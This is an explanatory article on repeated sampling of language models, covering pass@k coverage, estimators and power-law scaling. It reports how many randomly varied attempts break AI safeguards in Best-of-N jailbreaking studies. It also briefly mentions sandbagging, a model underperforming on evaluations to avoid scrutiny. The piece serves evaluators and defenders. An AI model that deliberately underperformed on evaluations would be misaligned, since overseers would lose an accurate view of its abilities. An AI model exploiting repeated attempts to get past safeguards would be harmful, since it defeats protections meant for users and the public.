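# Repeated sampling: how many attempts break AI safeguards and bring out hidden capabilities

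## What is repeated sampling, and why do evaluators and attackers both use it?

Repeated sampling means giving a language model the same task many times and counting the task as done if any answer succeeds. It works because language models pick their words partly at random, so even a very rare answer can turn up after enough attempts. Evaluators use repeated sampling to find out what a model can do at its best. People who want harmful help can use it too, because they need only one answer, and a model that refuses a request 999 times may comply on the thousandth.

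*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) is an early example of repeated sampling. It tested Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 short Python problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one answer each. When it wrote 100 answers per problem, at least one was right for 70.2% of the problems.

### Why the same question gets different answers

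A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the total so that they add up to one. The software draws the next token at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A different draw early on changes the scores for later tokens, so two answers to the same question can differ greatly.

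A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. If the only two candidate tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1, they have roughly 99% and 1% at temperature 0.5, and 75% and 25% at temperature 2. A low temperature suits a single attempt because the model sticks to its most likely answer, but a higher one suits many attempts because the answers vary more. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100, so testing at the wrong temperature understates what many attempts can achieve.

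At temperature 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so in theory the same request should always get the same answer, but in practice the answers differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that sending an open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The cause was the load on the server, which handles requests in batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers, and the resulting tiny rounding differences can change which of two closely scored tokens ranks higher. When the company's engineers kept the order of the additions constant, all 1,000 texts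 were identical.

Users of commercial models have less control over randomness. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes an option to fix the random seed but does not guarantee identical output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the temperature setting from their requests, and some values return an error. Outside testers of these models have to use the level of randomness the company sets.

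Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every possible text has some chance of appearing. That chance is the product of the probabilities of the text's tokens, so it shrinks fast as the text gets longer. A particular text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, appears about once in 38,000 samples. Usually many different texts would count as a success, and their chances add up. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Large Language Monkeys* that a model which gives every sequence a non-zero probability will solve every problem given unlimited samples.

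Repeated sampling can fail to produce a particular answer for two reasons. First, many systems discard unlikely tokens before the draw, so an answer that needs a discarded token will never appear. Chen and colleagues, for instance, kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Second, an answer can be so unlikely that finding it would take more attempts than anyone could run. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers per problem from each of the Pythia models, a family of fairly small open models, on a set of competitive programming problems, and none of the answers was correct.

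### The arithmetic of trying again

An attempt is one request to a model and the answer it returns. When the model works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools, the whole run is one attempt. The per-attempt success probability, written p, is the chance that a single attempt at a given task succeeds. It can vary widely for one model. In three problems that Chen and colleagues present, Codex's p was 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing certain elements of a list, and 0.005 for writing a function to undo a simple scrambling of a string.

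With N attempts, the only way to fail altogether is to fail N times in a row. If the attempts are independent, that happens with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If p = 1%, a single attempt fails 99% of the time. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If p = 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% with 100 attempts and 63% with 1,000.

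| p | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

The 63% recurs because 1/p attempts at a rare event always give about that chance of at least one success (1 − 1/e). The chance grows almost in proportion to N up to 1/p attempts, then soon becomes close to certain.

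Tests before release can miss rare failures that are likely to occur in public use. If a harmful request gets through once in 100,000 attempts, a tester who tries it 5,000 times has only a 5% chance of seeing it work, while a million attempts after release would almost surely include a success. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* notes that an evaluation might cover thousands of examples, while a model in public use might process billions of queries a day.

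The formula still holds if the wording changes at random with each attempt, as long as each wording is drawn independently; p is then the average over the possible wordings. It doesn't hold when someone learns from earlier failures. For that reason, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) excludes models that revise their own work after feedback and attackers who adapt their prompts.

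### One quantity with two names

Repeated sampling needs a judge, or verifier, to decide whether each attempt succeeded. For a program, the judge can be a set of automatic tests, and for a formal mathematical proof, it can be a proof checker. For harmful requests, the judge is a person or another model that reads the answer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that builds AI tests, classifies each answer as violating or non-violating under a written standard.

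An attacker has to get past safeguards, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as protective measures meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Safeguards include training a model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring, and banning accounts. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* separates safety tests, which send the harmful request unaltered, from jailbreak tests, which send an altered version. Repetition is relevant to both, since even an unaltered request that fails once may succeed within a thousand tries.

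Evaluators usually want a result for a whole set of tasks, so they measure coverage, or pass@N (usually written pass@k in the literature), which is the share of tasks that at least one of N attempts solves. The equivalent in jailbreak research is the attack success rate at N, the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts gets past the safeguards. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) labels it ASR@N. Both are the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over the tasks or requests, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Kazdan and colleagues use a single formula for solving mathematics problems and for breaking safeguards.

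Coverage should be calculated for each problem and then averaged, because averaging p first overstates it. Codex's three example problems have an average p of about 36%, which would give a 99% chance of success within 10 attempts under the formula. The real coverage at 10 attempts is 63%, because the easy problem is solved almost at once, the middling one 84% of the time and the hard one only 5% of the time. Hard problems keep the average down long after the easy ones are solved, so coverage over a large set of tasks climbs much more slowly than the table above would suggest, often roughly following a power law.

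### Estimating coverage from one batch

The obvious way to measure coverage at 100 attempts is to draw 100 answers to each task and note whether any succeeded. But that yields a single yes or no per task, so the result jumps around from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues draw a larger batch once and work out the rest by counting. Suppose an evaluator draws N answers to a task and C of them succeed. For any number of attempts k up to N, the estimated chance of at least one success is

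$$1-\frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick k answers from the whole batch, and the numerator is the number of ways to pick k answers that all fail. Their ratio is the share of k-answer selections that contain no success. If 1 answer in 200 is correct, half of all selections of 100 answers will miss it, so the estimated chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 50%. The evaluator repeats this for every task and averages the results.

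The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many batches. Any k answers from a batch of independent answers are themselves k independent attempts, so each selection contains only failures with probability (1 − p)^k, and averaging over all the selections does not change that. Chen and colleagues show that using C/N as the estimate of p in the single-task formula gives results that are consistently too low. For a task with a true p of 0.5% and batches of 200, the correct chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 39%, but this method gives 33% on average.

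*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the same 200 answers also give coverage at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, without rerunning the experiment for each. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two conditions for the method, that the answers must be independent draws and that N must be reasonably large compared with k. The estimator is undefined when k is greater than N, so a batch of 200 can't directly measure what happens after 10,000 attempts. Anyone who wants that number has to draw more answers or extrapolate.

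### What depends on the number of attempts

Repeated sampling, like better prompts and a little extra training, is a tool of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Chen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if such methods can bring the ability out, even when the model does not show it by default. Codex gave them an example, because it wrote worse code than it could when its prompt contained code with subtle bugs, and the gap grew with model size. Its training to continue text in the style of what came before can explain this without assuming that it was hiding its ability. Sandbagging, which covers any performance below real capability on an evaluation, is more worrying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions avoiding further scrutiny or restrictions as a possible reason for it.

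A single capability score is hard to interpret, because one model can score 28.8% or 70.2% on the same problems depending on how many answers the evaluator draws. A company deciding whether a model is safe to release has to know which of those figures is relevant to the danger it is worried about.

If a model hides an ability in a way that only makes good answers rare, repeated sampling should reveal it, given enough attempts. But if the hiding lowers p, the chance of a good answer on each attempt, to one in a billion, no realistic test will find one, and the model will look the same as one that lacks the ability.

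A defender has to decide what query budget to assume, meaning the number of attempts an attacker can make. If a harmful request gets past a safeguard 0.1% of the time, the safeguard will probably withstand 100 attempts at that request, but it has only a 37% chance of withstanding 1,000.

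## How fast does success grow with attempts on ordinary tasks and against safeguards?

In July 2024, Brown and colleagues published measurements of how success grows with the number of attempts on ordinary tasks, using mathematics and programming problems. In December, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reported the same kind of measurement against safeguards, using harmful requests. Both studies made up to 10,000 attempts, and success mostly kept rising, but each further gain took many more attempts than the last. Tests of newer models only partly agree with these results. Some models gain a lot from three retries, while on very hard mathematics GPT-5 gained almost nothing from the last 16 of its 32 attempts.

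### Mathematics and programming problems

Brown and colleagues used five public sets of problems. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems and MATH contains harder ones, and the group picked 128 at random from each. MiniF2F-MATH has 130 problems that the model must prove in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. CodeContests contains competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite contains issues that people reported in real software projects. Two of Meta's Llama 3 models wrote 10,000 answers per problem on every set except SWE-bench Lite. There, an open model called DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct worked as an agent that could search and edit a project's files, and the group stopped at 250 attempts per issue to limit the cost.

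The agent fixed 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system of the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed 43%. Repeated attempts could also be cheaper. With the same software tools, five attempts per issue by the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue by Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

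A small model with many attempts can beat a large one with few, depending on the task. With the same amount of computation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts) always had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter one on GSM8K, MATH and the Lean proofs, but the larger model almost always did better on CodeContests.

The group also tested much weaker models on MATH and CodeContests. Google's Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the CodeContests problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, a more than 300-fold increase. Over the same range, Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH.

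That 57% probably exaggerates what Pythia-160M can do. An attempt at a MATH problem counted as correct if the final answer was right, even if the reasoning was wrong. *Beyond Pass@k* argues that when answers are numbers, coverage increasingly reflects luck as the number of attempts becomes very large. Guessing helps much less on CodeContests, where a program has to pass hidden tests, so Gemma-2B's 7.1% there is better evidence that repetition can bring out an ability that a single attempt almost never shows. Every Pythia model scored zero on CodeContests, and Brown and colleagues suspect that these models saw too little code in training.

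All these figures assume a judge that recognises a right answer when one appears, which someone solving a new word problem usually lacks.

### Harmful requests

Hughes and colleagues took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public test set for safeguards. They sent each request up to 10,000 times, varying it at random, and stopped when an attempt succeeded. GPT-4o judged the answers, and people checked every answer it flagged as harmful. An answer counted as a success if it gave information relevant to the request, even if incomplete. Some successes may therefore have been of little practical use, although the group describes most as comprehensive.

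GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 89% of the requests within 10,000 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78%. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet received each request only once and unchanged, it complied with one of the 159 requests (0.6%).

Much of the increase came early. The attack success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. Across the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the requests that succeeded within 10,000 attempts did so within the first 100. For Google's Gemini models, the figure was only 22% to 30%, so a test that stopped at 100 attempts would have missed most of the successful requests.

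After 500 attempts, randomly varied requests had succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as unaltered ones, depending on the model. In the experiments on ordinary tasks, by contrast, Brown and colleagues kept the question the same and relied on the random choice of tokens.

After 7,200 attempts, Hughes and colleagues had succeeded with 87% of the requests they sent to GPT-4o as text, but only 56% of those they sent as images. A Llama 3 model with an additional defence called circuit breakers still gave harmful answers to 52% of the text requests within 10,000 attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reports a 93% success rate against a later model, GPT-4.1-mini, after 1,000 randomly varied attempts.

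### The formula that fits most of the curves

Both groups found that the same kind of formula described most of their results:

$$-\log(\text{success}) \approx aN^{-b}$$

Here "success" means coverage for ordinary tasks and the attack success rate for harmful requests, and the logarithm is natural. The formula gives a success rate of e^(−a) for one attempt, so a sets the starting level. The exponent b determines how fast success improves with more attempts. Making ten times as many attempts divides −log(success) by 10^b, which is about 2 if b is 0.3 and about 3 if b is 0.5.

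When success is high, −log(success) nearly equals the failure rate. At 90% success, for example, it is 0.105, while the failure rate is 0.1. In that range, the failure rate approximately follows a power law in the number of attempts, and an exponent of 0.3 means that halving the failures takes ten times as many attempts. The formula describes the average over a set of tasks, and no single task follows it.

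Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) fitted the formula to part of each group's data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using the Pythia models' answers to the 128 MATH problems and the text versions of the 159 harmful requests. The last two columns below follow from their values of a and b.

| Model | Test | a | b | Ten times the attempts divide −log(success) by | Fitted success at 10,000 attempts |
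|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | MATH | 8.026 | 0.194 | 1.6 | 26% |
| Pythia 160M | MATH | 6.591 | 0.280 | 1.9 | 61% |
| Pythia 410M | MATH | 5.524 | 0.286 | 1.9 | 67% |
| Pythia 1B | MATH | 5.452 | 0.315 | 2.1 | 74% |
| Pythia 2.8B | MATH | 4.104 | 0.336 | 2.2 | 83% |
| Pythia 6.9B | MATH | 4.255 | 0.348 | 2.2 | 84% |
| Pythia 12B | MATH | 4.113 | 0.370 | 2.3 | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Harmful requests | 6.296 | 0.256 | 1.8 | 55% |
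| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Harmful requests | 6.158 | 0.303 | 2.0 | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmful requests | 3.436 | 0.312 | 2.1 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | Harmful requests | 3.639 | 0.395 | 2.5 | 91% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Harmful requests | 2.630 | 0.448 | 2.8 | 96% |
| GPT-4o mini | Harmful requests | 3.637 | 0.492 | 3.1 | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Harmful requests | no fit | no fit | – | – |

(The original table has "Claude 3.5 Opus", presumably a slip for Claude 3 Opus, the model that Hughes and colleagues tested.)

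The fitted values are close to the measured ones. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the formula gives 82% at 10,000 attempts, while the measured rate is 78%. If the formula's exponent held beyond the tested range, increasing attempts from 10,000 to 100,000 would raise the success rate from the measured 78% to about 89%.

The exponents for the two kinds of test overlap, ranging from 0.19 to 0.37 for mathematics and from 0.26 to 0.49 for harmful requests. The jailbreak exponents are somewhat higher on the whole, but differences between the models tested could explain the gap. The mathematics figures come from small open models, while most of the jailbreak figures come from leading commercial models of 2024. Among the Pythia models alone, the exponent nearly doubles from the smallest to the largest.

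The sampling methods also differed. Brown and colleagues drew all 10,000 answers to every problem, but the jailbreak runs stopped at the first success. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect this is why two ways of estimating the exponent agreed less well for the jailbreak data. A fair comparison of ordinary tasks and jailbreaks would need the same models and sampling method for both.

When Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of N in their 2024 work, the curves for models of one family looked like copies of each other, shifted sideways. If they were exact copies, a larger model would need a fixed fraction of a smaller model's attempts to reach any given coverage. But a sideways shift changes only a, and in the table b differs greatly among the Pythia models, so the rule is at best a rough one for them.

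Several curves departed from the formula:

- On the Lean proofs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage did not follow it closely.
- Against harmful requests, Llama 3 8B Instruct failed faster than any power law, because every request succeeded within the allowed number of attempts.
- GPT-4o's attack success rate also rose slightly faster than the formula predicts.
- Claude 3 Opus's curve levelled off at large N, but this was an artefact of the grading. A run stopped when the automatic judge reported a success, and if a person later overruled the judge, the request counted as a failure without getting its remaining attempts.

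*Escaping Alignment* disputes that the jailbreak exponent b is constant. In its model of attacks on small open models, b increases slowly with N. The paper argues that an even faster rise late in such curves may come from the limited number of test requests.

### Does growth flatten on the hardest problems?

The formula implies that success approaches 100% with enough attempts, but some models have improved much more slowly than it predicts on difficult mathematics. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 problems from FrontierMath, the research organisation's collection of very hard problems. It also gives results for 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web.

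| Attempts per problem | GPT-5 coverage | Gain from doubling (points) | ChatGPT Agent coverage | Gain from doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – | 27% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | – | – |

The exponent of GPT-5's curve fell from about 0.2 between one and two attempts to about 0.06 between 16 and 32. If it had stayed at its initial value, every doubling would have added about 5 points and 32 attempts would have solved about 56% of the problems. ChatGPT Agent's curve also flattened, but more slowly.

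Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that neither it nor any other model had solved, and it solved none of them. This makes it unlikely that a few more attempts would have solved many of the unsolved problems, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 would never solve them. If GPT-5 had a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail all 132 attempts about 88% of the time.

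Changing the model or its tools helped more than repeating GPT-5's runs. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved, and Epoch AI thinks web search is the likely reason. GPT-5 solved only one such problem in 32 runs. Together, various models solved 57% of the set in 127 runs.

From these figures, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50%, and that all the models of the time combined would level off below 70%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later reported that the newer GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the same tiers of problems, more than GPT-5 had scored in 32 attempts.

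On Tier 4, the 48 hardest problems, GPT-5.4 solved 38% in ten attempts. All models tested up to that point had together solved only 20 of the 48. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% for that later model on a revised version of Tier 4. A flat curve therefore reflects the limits of a particular model with particular tools and is a poor guide to what the next model will find difficult.

### More attempts or longer ones?

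An attempt can be a few lines of text or several days of work, so the number of attempts doesn't fully measure effort. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of repetition from that of longer attempts. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 of Paul Erdős's unsolved problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra got one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and solved two.

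Further attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups, raised the number of solved problems from two to five. Overall, GPT-6 Astra solved the original two in every attempt (six of six and four of four) and the other three in some attempts (two of four, one of three and one of three). Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems, mostly two to five per problem, produced no solutions. The total cost rose from roughly $20,000 after the first round to more than $220,000.

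Longer attempts, rather than repetition, may explain the whole gain. Every successful attempt at the three additional problems cost more than the original limit of $300, between $363 and $1,384. To find out, Epoch AI would have to vary the number of attempts and the budget separately, which it suggests for future work.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. The team, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. Models could use 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens and submit up to 999 answers within one run. For the five sets outside cybersecurity, the team then compared using a fixed number of tokens in one long run with splitting them across several shorter, independent runs.

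Spreading the effort over separate attempts helped most on medical and expert-knowledge questions answered without tools. It helped least on tasks such as software engineering, where the computer environment keeps the model's earlier changes. One plausible reason is that each new attempt starts without the progress made in the one before. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually scored higher with large token budgets. That result concerns total effort, so success could still level off when a model merely repeats attempts of the same length.

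### How much do a few retries add?

Current agents can show large gains within four attempts, but the size of the gain varies widely between models. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. The three extra attempts cut GPT-6 Astra's failures by a factor of 15 and GPT-5.6 Sol's by a factor of 1.4.

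But a model that does well on its first attempt does not always gain much from more attempts. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models four attempts at each of 250 tasks that required finding and repairing security flaws in software. The table shows three of the models.

| Model | Coverage, one attempt | Coverage, four attempts | Tasks solved every time | Tasks solved one to three times | Tasks never solved |
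|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 132 | 66 | 52 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 138 | 44 | 68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 92 | 92 | 66 |

Retries add coverage only on tasks that a model solves some of the time. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent of the 11 models, so it had fewer such tasks and gained less from retries. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was far less reliable but had slightly higher coverage after four attempts. Those four attempts cost about 16 cents, compared with $3.87 for one attempt by GPT-6 Astra. Sampling a cheap model several times can still save money, as Brown and colleagues found in 2024, provided that something can pick out the successful repair.

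The models also failed on different tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 198 tasks at least once, but Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon together solved 226. Some failures may not reflect a lack of ability, because Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues counted an attempt as failed when the model's provider declined the request, for example because a safety filter blocked it.

Training can make a model more consistent without widening the range of problems it solves. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. In one comparison, single-attempt success rose from 19.7% to 31.6%, but only 12 of 377 questions were newly solved. Most of the improvement must have come from more reliable answers to questions the model could already answer some of the time.

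*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) cites several studies in which training for reasoning improved success on the first attempt but reduced coverage at large N. Researchers often attribute this to less variety in the model's reasoning, which makes a second attempt more likely to repeat the first one's mistake. The same effect might have contributed to GPT-5's flat curve, but testing that would require a version of the model from before this training.

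*Beyond Pass@k* argues that some of the lost coverage may have been lucky guessing rather than ability. That objection applies less to FrontierMath, because its answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions that a model is very unlikely to guess.

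## Why do both curves look like power laws when no single task follows one?

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially as N grows. When p is 10%, the failure rate is about 10% after 22 attempts, 1% after 44 and 0.1% after 66. Measured failure rates averaged over many tasks fall far more slowly.

Both curves look like power laws because tasks differ in difficulty. Once the easy ones are solved, the average depends on a shrinking group of very hard ones. Schaeffer and colleagues worked out which mixtures of easy and hard tasks produce a power law. Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether attacks on safeguards have such a mixture.

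### An example with an exact answer

Suppose p takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often across a large set of tasks. The average failure rate after N attempts is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N\,dp=\frac{1}{N+1}$$

The average failure rate across tasks is 10% after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. Making ten times as many attempts leaves about a tenth of the failures, which is a power law with an exponent of 1, even though the failure rate on each task falls exponentially.

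The average slows down because the unsolved tasks are increasingly the hard ones. At the start, p averages 50%. Among the tasks still unsolved after N attempts, it averages 1/(N + 2), which is about 9% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. Each new attempt therefore solves a smaller fraction of the remaining tasks.

A few very hard tasks are enough to produce the power law. Removing the hardest 1% of tasks leaves p ranging evenly from 1% to 100%. The failure rate is then 0.37% instead of 1% after 99 attempts, and about 4 in 100 million instead of 1 in 1,000 after 999 attempts, so it no longer follows a power law.

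### The condition for a power law

Schaeffer and colleagues proved two theorems about the density of p, or how common each value of p is among the tasks. The first is that if the density is close to Cp^(b−1) for small p, where C and b are positive constants, then −log(success) approaches a power law with exponent b as N grows.

The proof starts from the average failure rate, which is the integral of (1 − p)^N times the density. For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), and this is negligible once p is many times larger than 1/N. Only the density near zero matters, so Cp^(b−1) can replace the whole density. Substituting u = Np gives

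$$\int_0^\infty Cp^{b-1}e^{-Np}\,dp=CN^{-b}\int_0^\infty u^{b-1}e^{-u}\,du=C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}$$

The last integral is the gamma function Γ(b), which does not depend on N. When success is close to 100%, −log(success) nearly equals the failure rate, so both follow the same power law. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation of the same result.

If the density is close to Cp^(b−1), the share of tasks with p below a small value x is proportional to x^b. With b = 0.3, half as many tasks have a p below 0.01% as have one below 0.1%. N attempts solve most tasks whose p is well above 1/N and few whose p is well below it. Ten times as many attempts lower that threshold tenfold, which halves the number of unsolved tasks.

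The second theorem is the converse. If −log(success) follows a power law with exponent b for large N, the density near zero must behave like p^(b−1). The theorem requires that the density is continuous and well behaved near zero, and that no group of tasks has a p of exactly zero. If 5% of the tasks were impossible, for example, the failure rate would level off at 5%.

Several standard distributions show how much depends on the region near zero:

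| Distribution of p across tasks | Failure rate for large N |
|---|---|
| The same p for every task | (1 − p)^N, exponential |
| Even between 0 and a maximum m | 1/(mN), power law with exponent 1 |
| Even between a minimum above 0 and a maximum | Exponential, apart from a factor of 1/N |
| Any continuous density with a positive value c at zero | c/N, power law with exponent 1 |
| Beta distribution with parameters α and β | Proportional to N^(−α), power law with exponent α |

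In the second row, lowering the maximum p from 100% to 1% makes the failure rate at large N 100 times higher but leaves the exponent at 1. A curve's starting level and exponent can therefore vary separately.

### The Beta distribution

The Beta distribution is a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). Near zero, the second factor is close to 1, so the exponent is α, while β affects only the constant in front. The exact average failure rate is

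$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

With α = 0.3 and β = 1, the average p is 23%. The table compares a set of tasks with this distribution to a set where every task has p = 23%.

| Attempts | Failure rate, every p = 23% | Failure rate, Beta distribution | Average p of the unsolved tasks, Beta distribution |
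|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 13% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 44.1% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 4 in a trillion | 22.5% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 11.3% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 5.7% | 0.003% |

The two sets look the same after one attempt, so a single-attempt score gives little information about what many attempts would achieve. The last column also shows how to interpret the exponent, because after many attempts the average p of the unsolved tasks is roughly the exponent divided by N.

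Schaeffer and colleagues looked for this pattern in the Pythia models' answers to the 128 MATH problems and in the results for the 159 harmful requests. The Kumaraswamy distribution, a close relative of the Beta distribution, fitted the values of p well, but they had to add an adjustable maximum because in most cases the highest p was far below 1, such as 0.1 or 0.01.

They also plotted a separate curve for every problem and request and found that each fell exponentially. This check is weaker than it looks because they calculated the curves with the counting formula that Chen and colleagues introduced for Codex, which uses only the total number of successes in a batch. With more than a few successes, this formula gives a nearly exponential curve whether or not the attempts were independent. For the mathematics problems, the better argument for an exponential curve is that Brown and colleagues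 drew every answer independently.

The theorems also describe only what happens as success approaches 100%, and many measured curves are far below that. The fitted curve for Pythia 70M reaches only 26% after 10,000 attempts. Even an exact Beta distribution does not give a constant exponent in that range. In the example above, the exponent of −log(success) falls from 0.40 between 1 and 10 attempts to 0.31 between 1,000 and 10,000, while the exponent of the failure rate rises from 0.24 to 0.30. So a small drift in a measured exponent is not evidence against a power law at larger N.

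### An independent derivation

Levi (2024) had already reached a similar result for ordinary tasks in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*. Levi imagined a model that has memorised every answer but sometimes fails to retrieve it, and whose chance of failure varies from task to task. If those chances follow a Beta distribution, the average failure rate shrinks as a power law in the number of attempts. Fitting this formula to Brown and colleagues' curves for mathematics and code gave exponents of about 0.35, close to those of the larger Pythia models. The fitted formula also has a ceiling, so coverage can level off below 100%.

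Levi then fitted the same curves by assuming that all tasks are equally hard but later attempts increasingly repeat earlier ones. Under this assumption, N attempts are worth only 1 + 2^(−κ) + … + N^(−κ) independent ones, where κ is a constant. This also fitted well, so the shape of a curve can't show on its own that differences in difficulty are the cause. But the repetition account can't be literally true of Brown and colleagues' data, because they drew the answers independently. Levi presents it only as an effective description.

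### When failures fall faster than a power law

The theorems explain why Llama 3 8B Instruct's failures fell faster than any power law. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, every harmful request succeeded within the permitted attempts, so none had a p very close to zero. The requests resemble the set of tasks with the hardest 1% removed.

The failure rate can also fall faster than any power law without a minimum p. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adds a second case to the first theorem, in which p can be arbitrarily small but very small values are extremely rare, with a density near zero of at most C exp(−c/p^α) for some positive C, c and α. With only 159 requests, nobody could tell such a distribution from one with a true minimum.

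Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack can cause the same change. They tested open models from the Llama and OLMo families on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, and on other sets. They sent the requests both unaltered and with additions designed to weaken the safeguards, and another model, Mistral-7B, judged the answers. For unaltered requests and weak attacks, they describe the failure rate as a power law, and for strong attacks they add an exponential factor:

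$$\text{failure rate}\approx C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}$$

Here ν has the same role as b, and μ measures how vulnerable the safest requests are. In their model, the safest requests have a 1 − e^(−μ) chance of getting a harmful answer on each attempt, which is roughly μ when μ is small. If μ is 0, some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, and the formula reduces to Schaeffer and colleagues' power law.

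A small μ has little effect at first but a large one later. If μ is 0.001, the exponential factor is 0.90 after 100 attempts, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.00005 after 10,000. Results from a test that stopped at 100 attempts would look like a plain power law.

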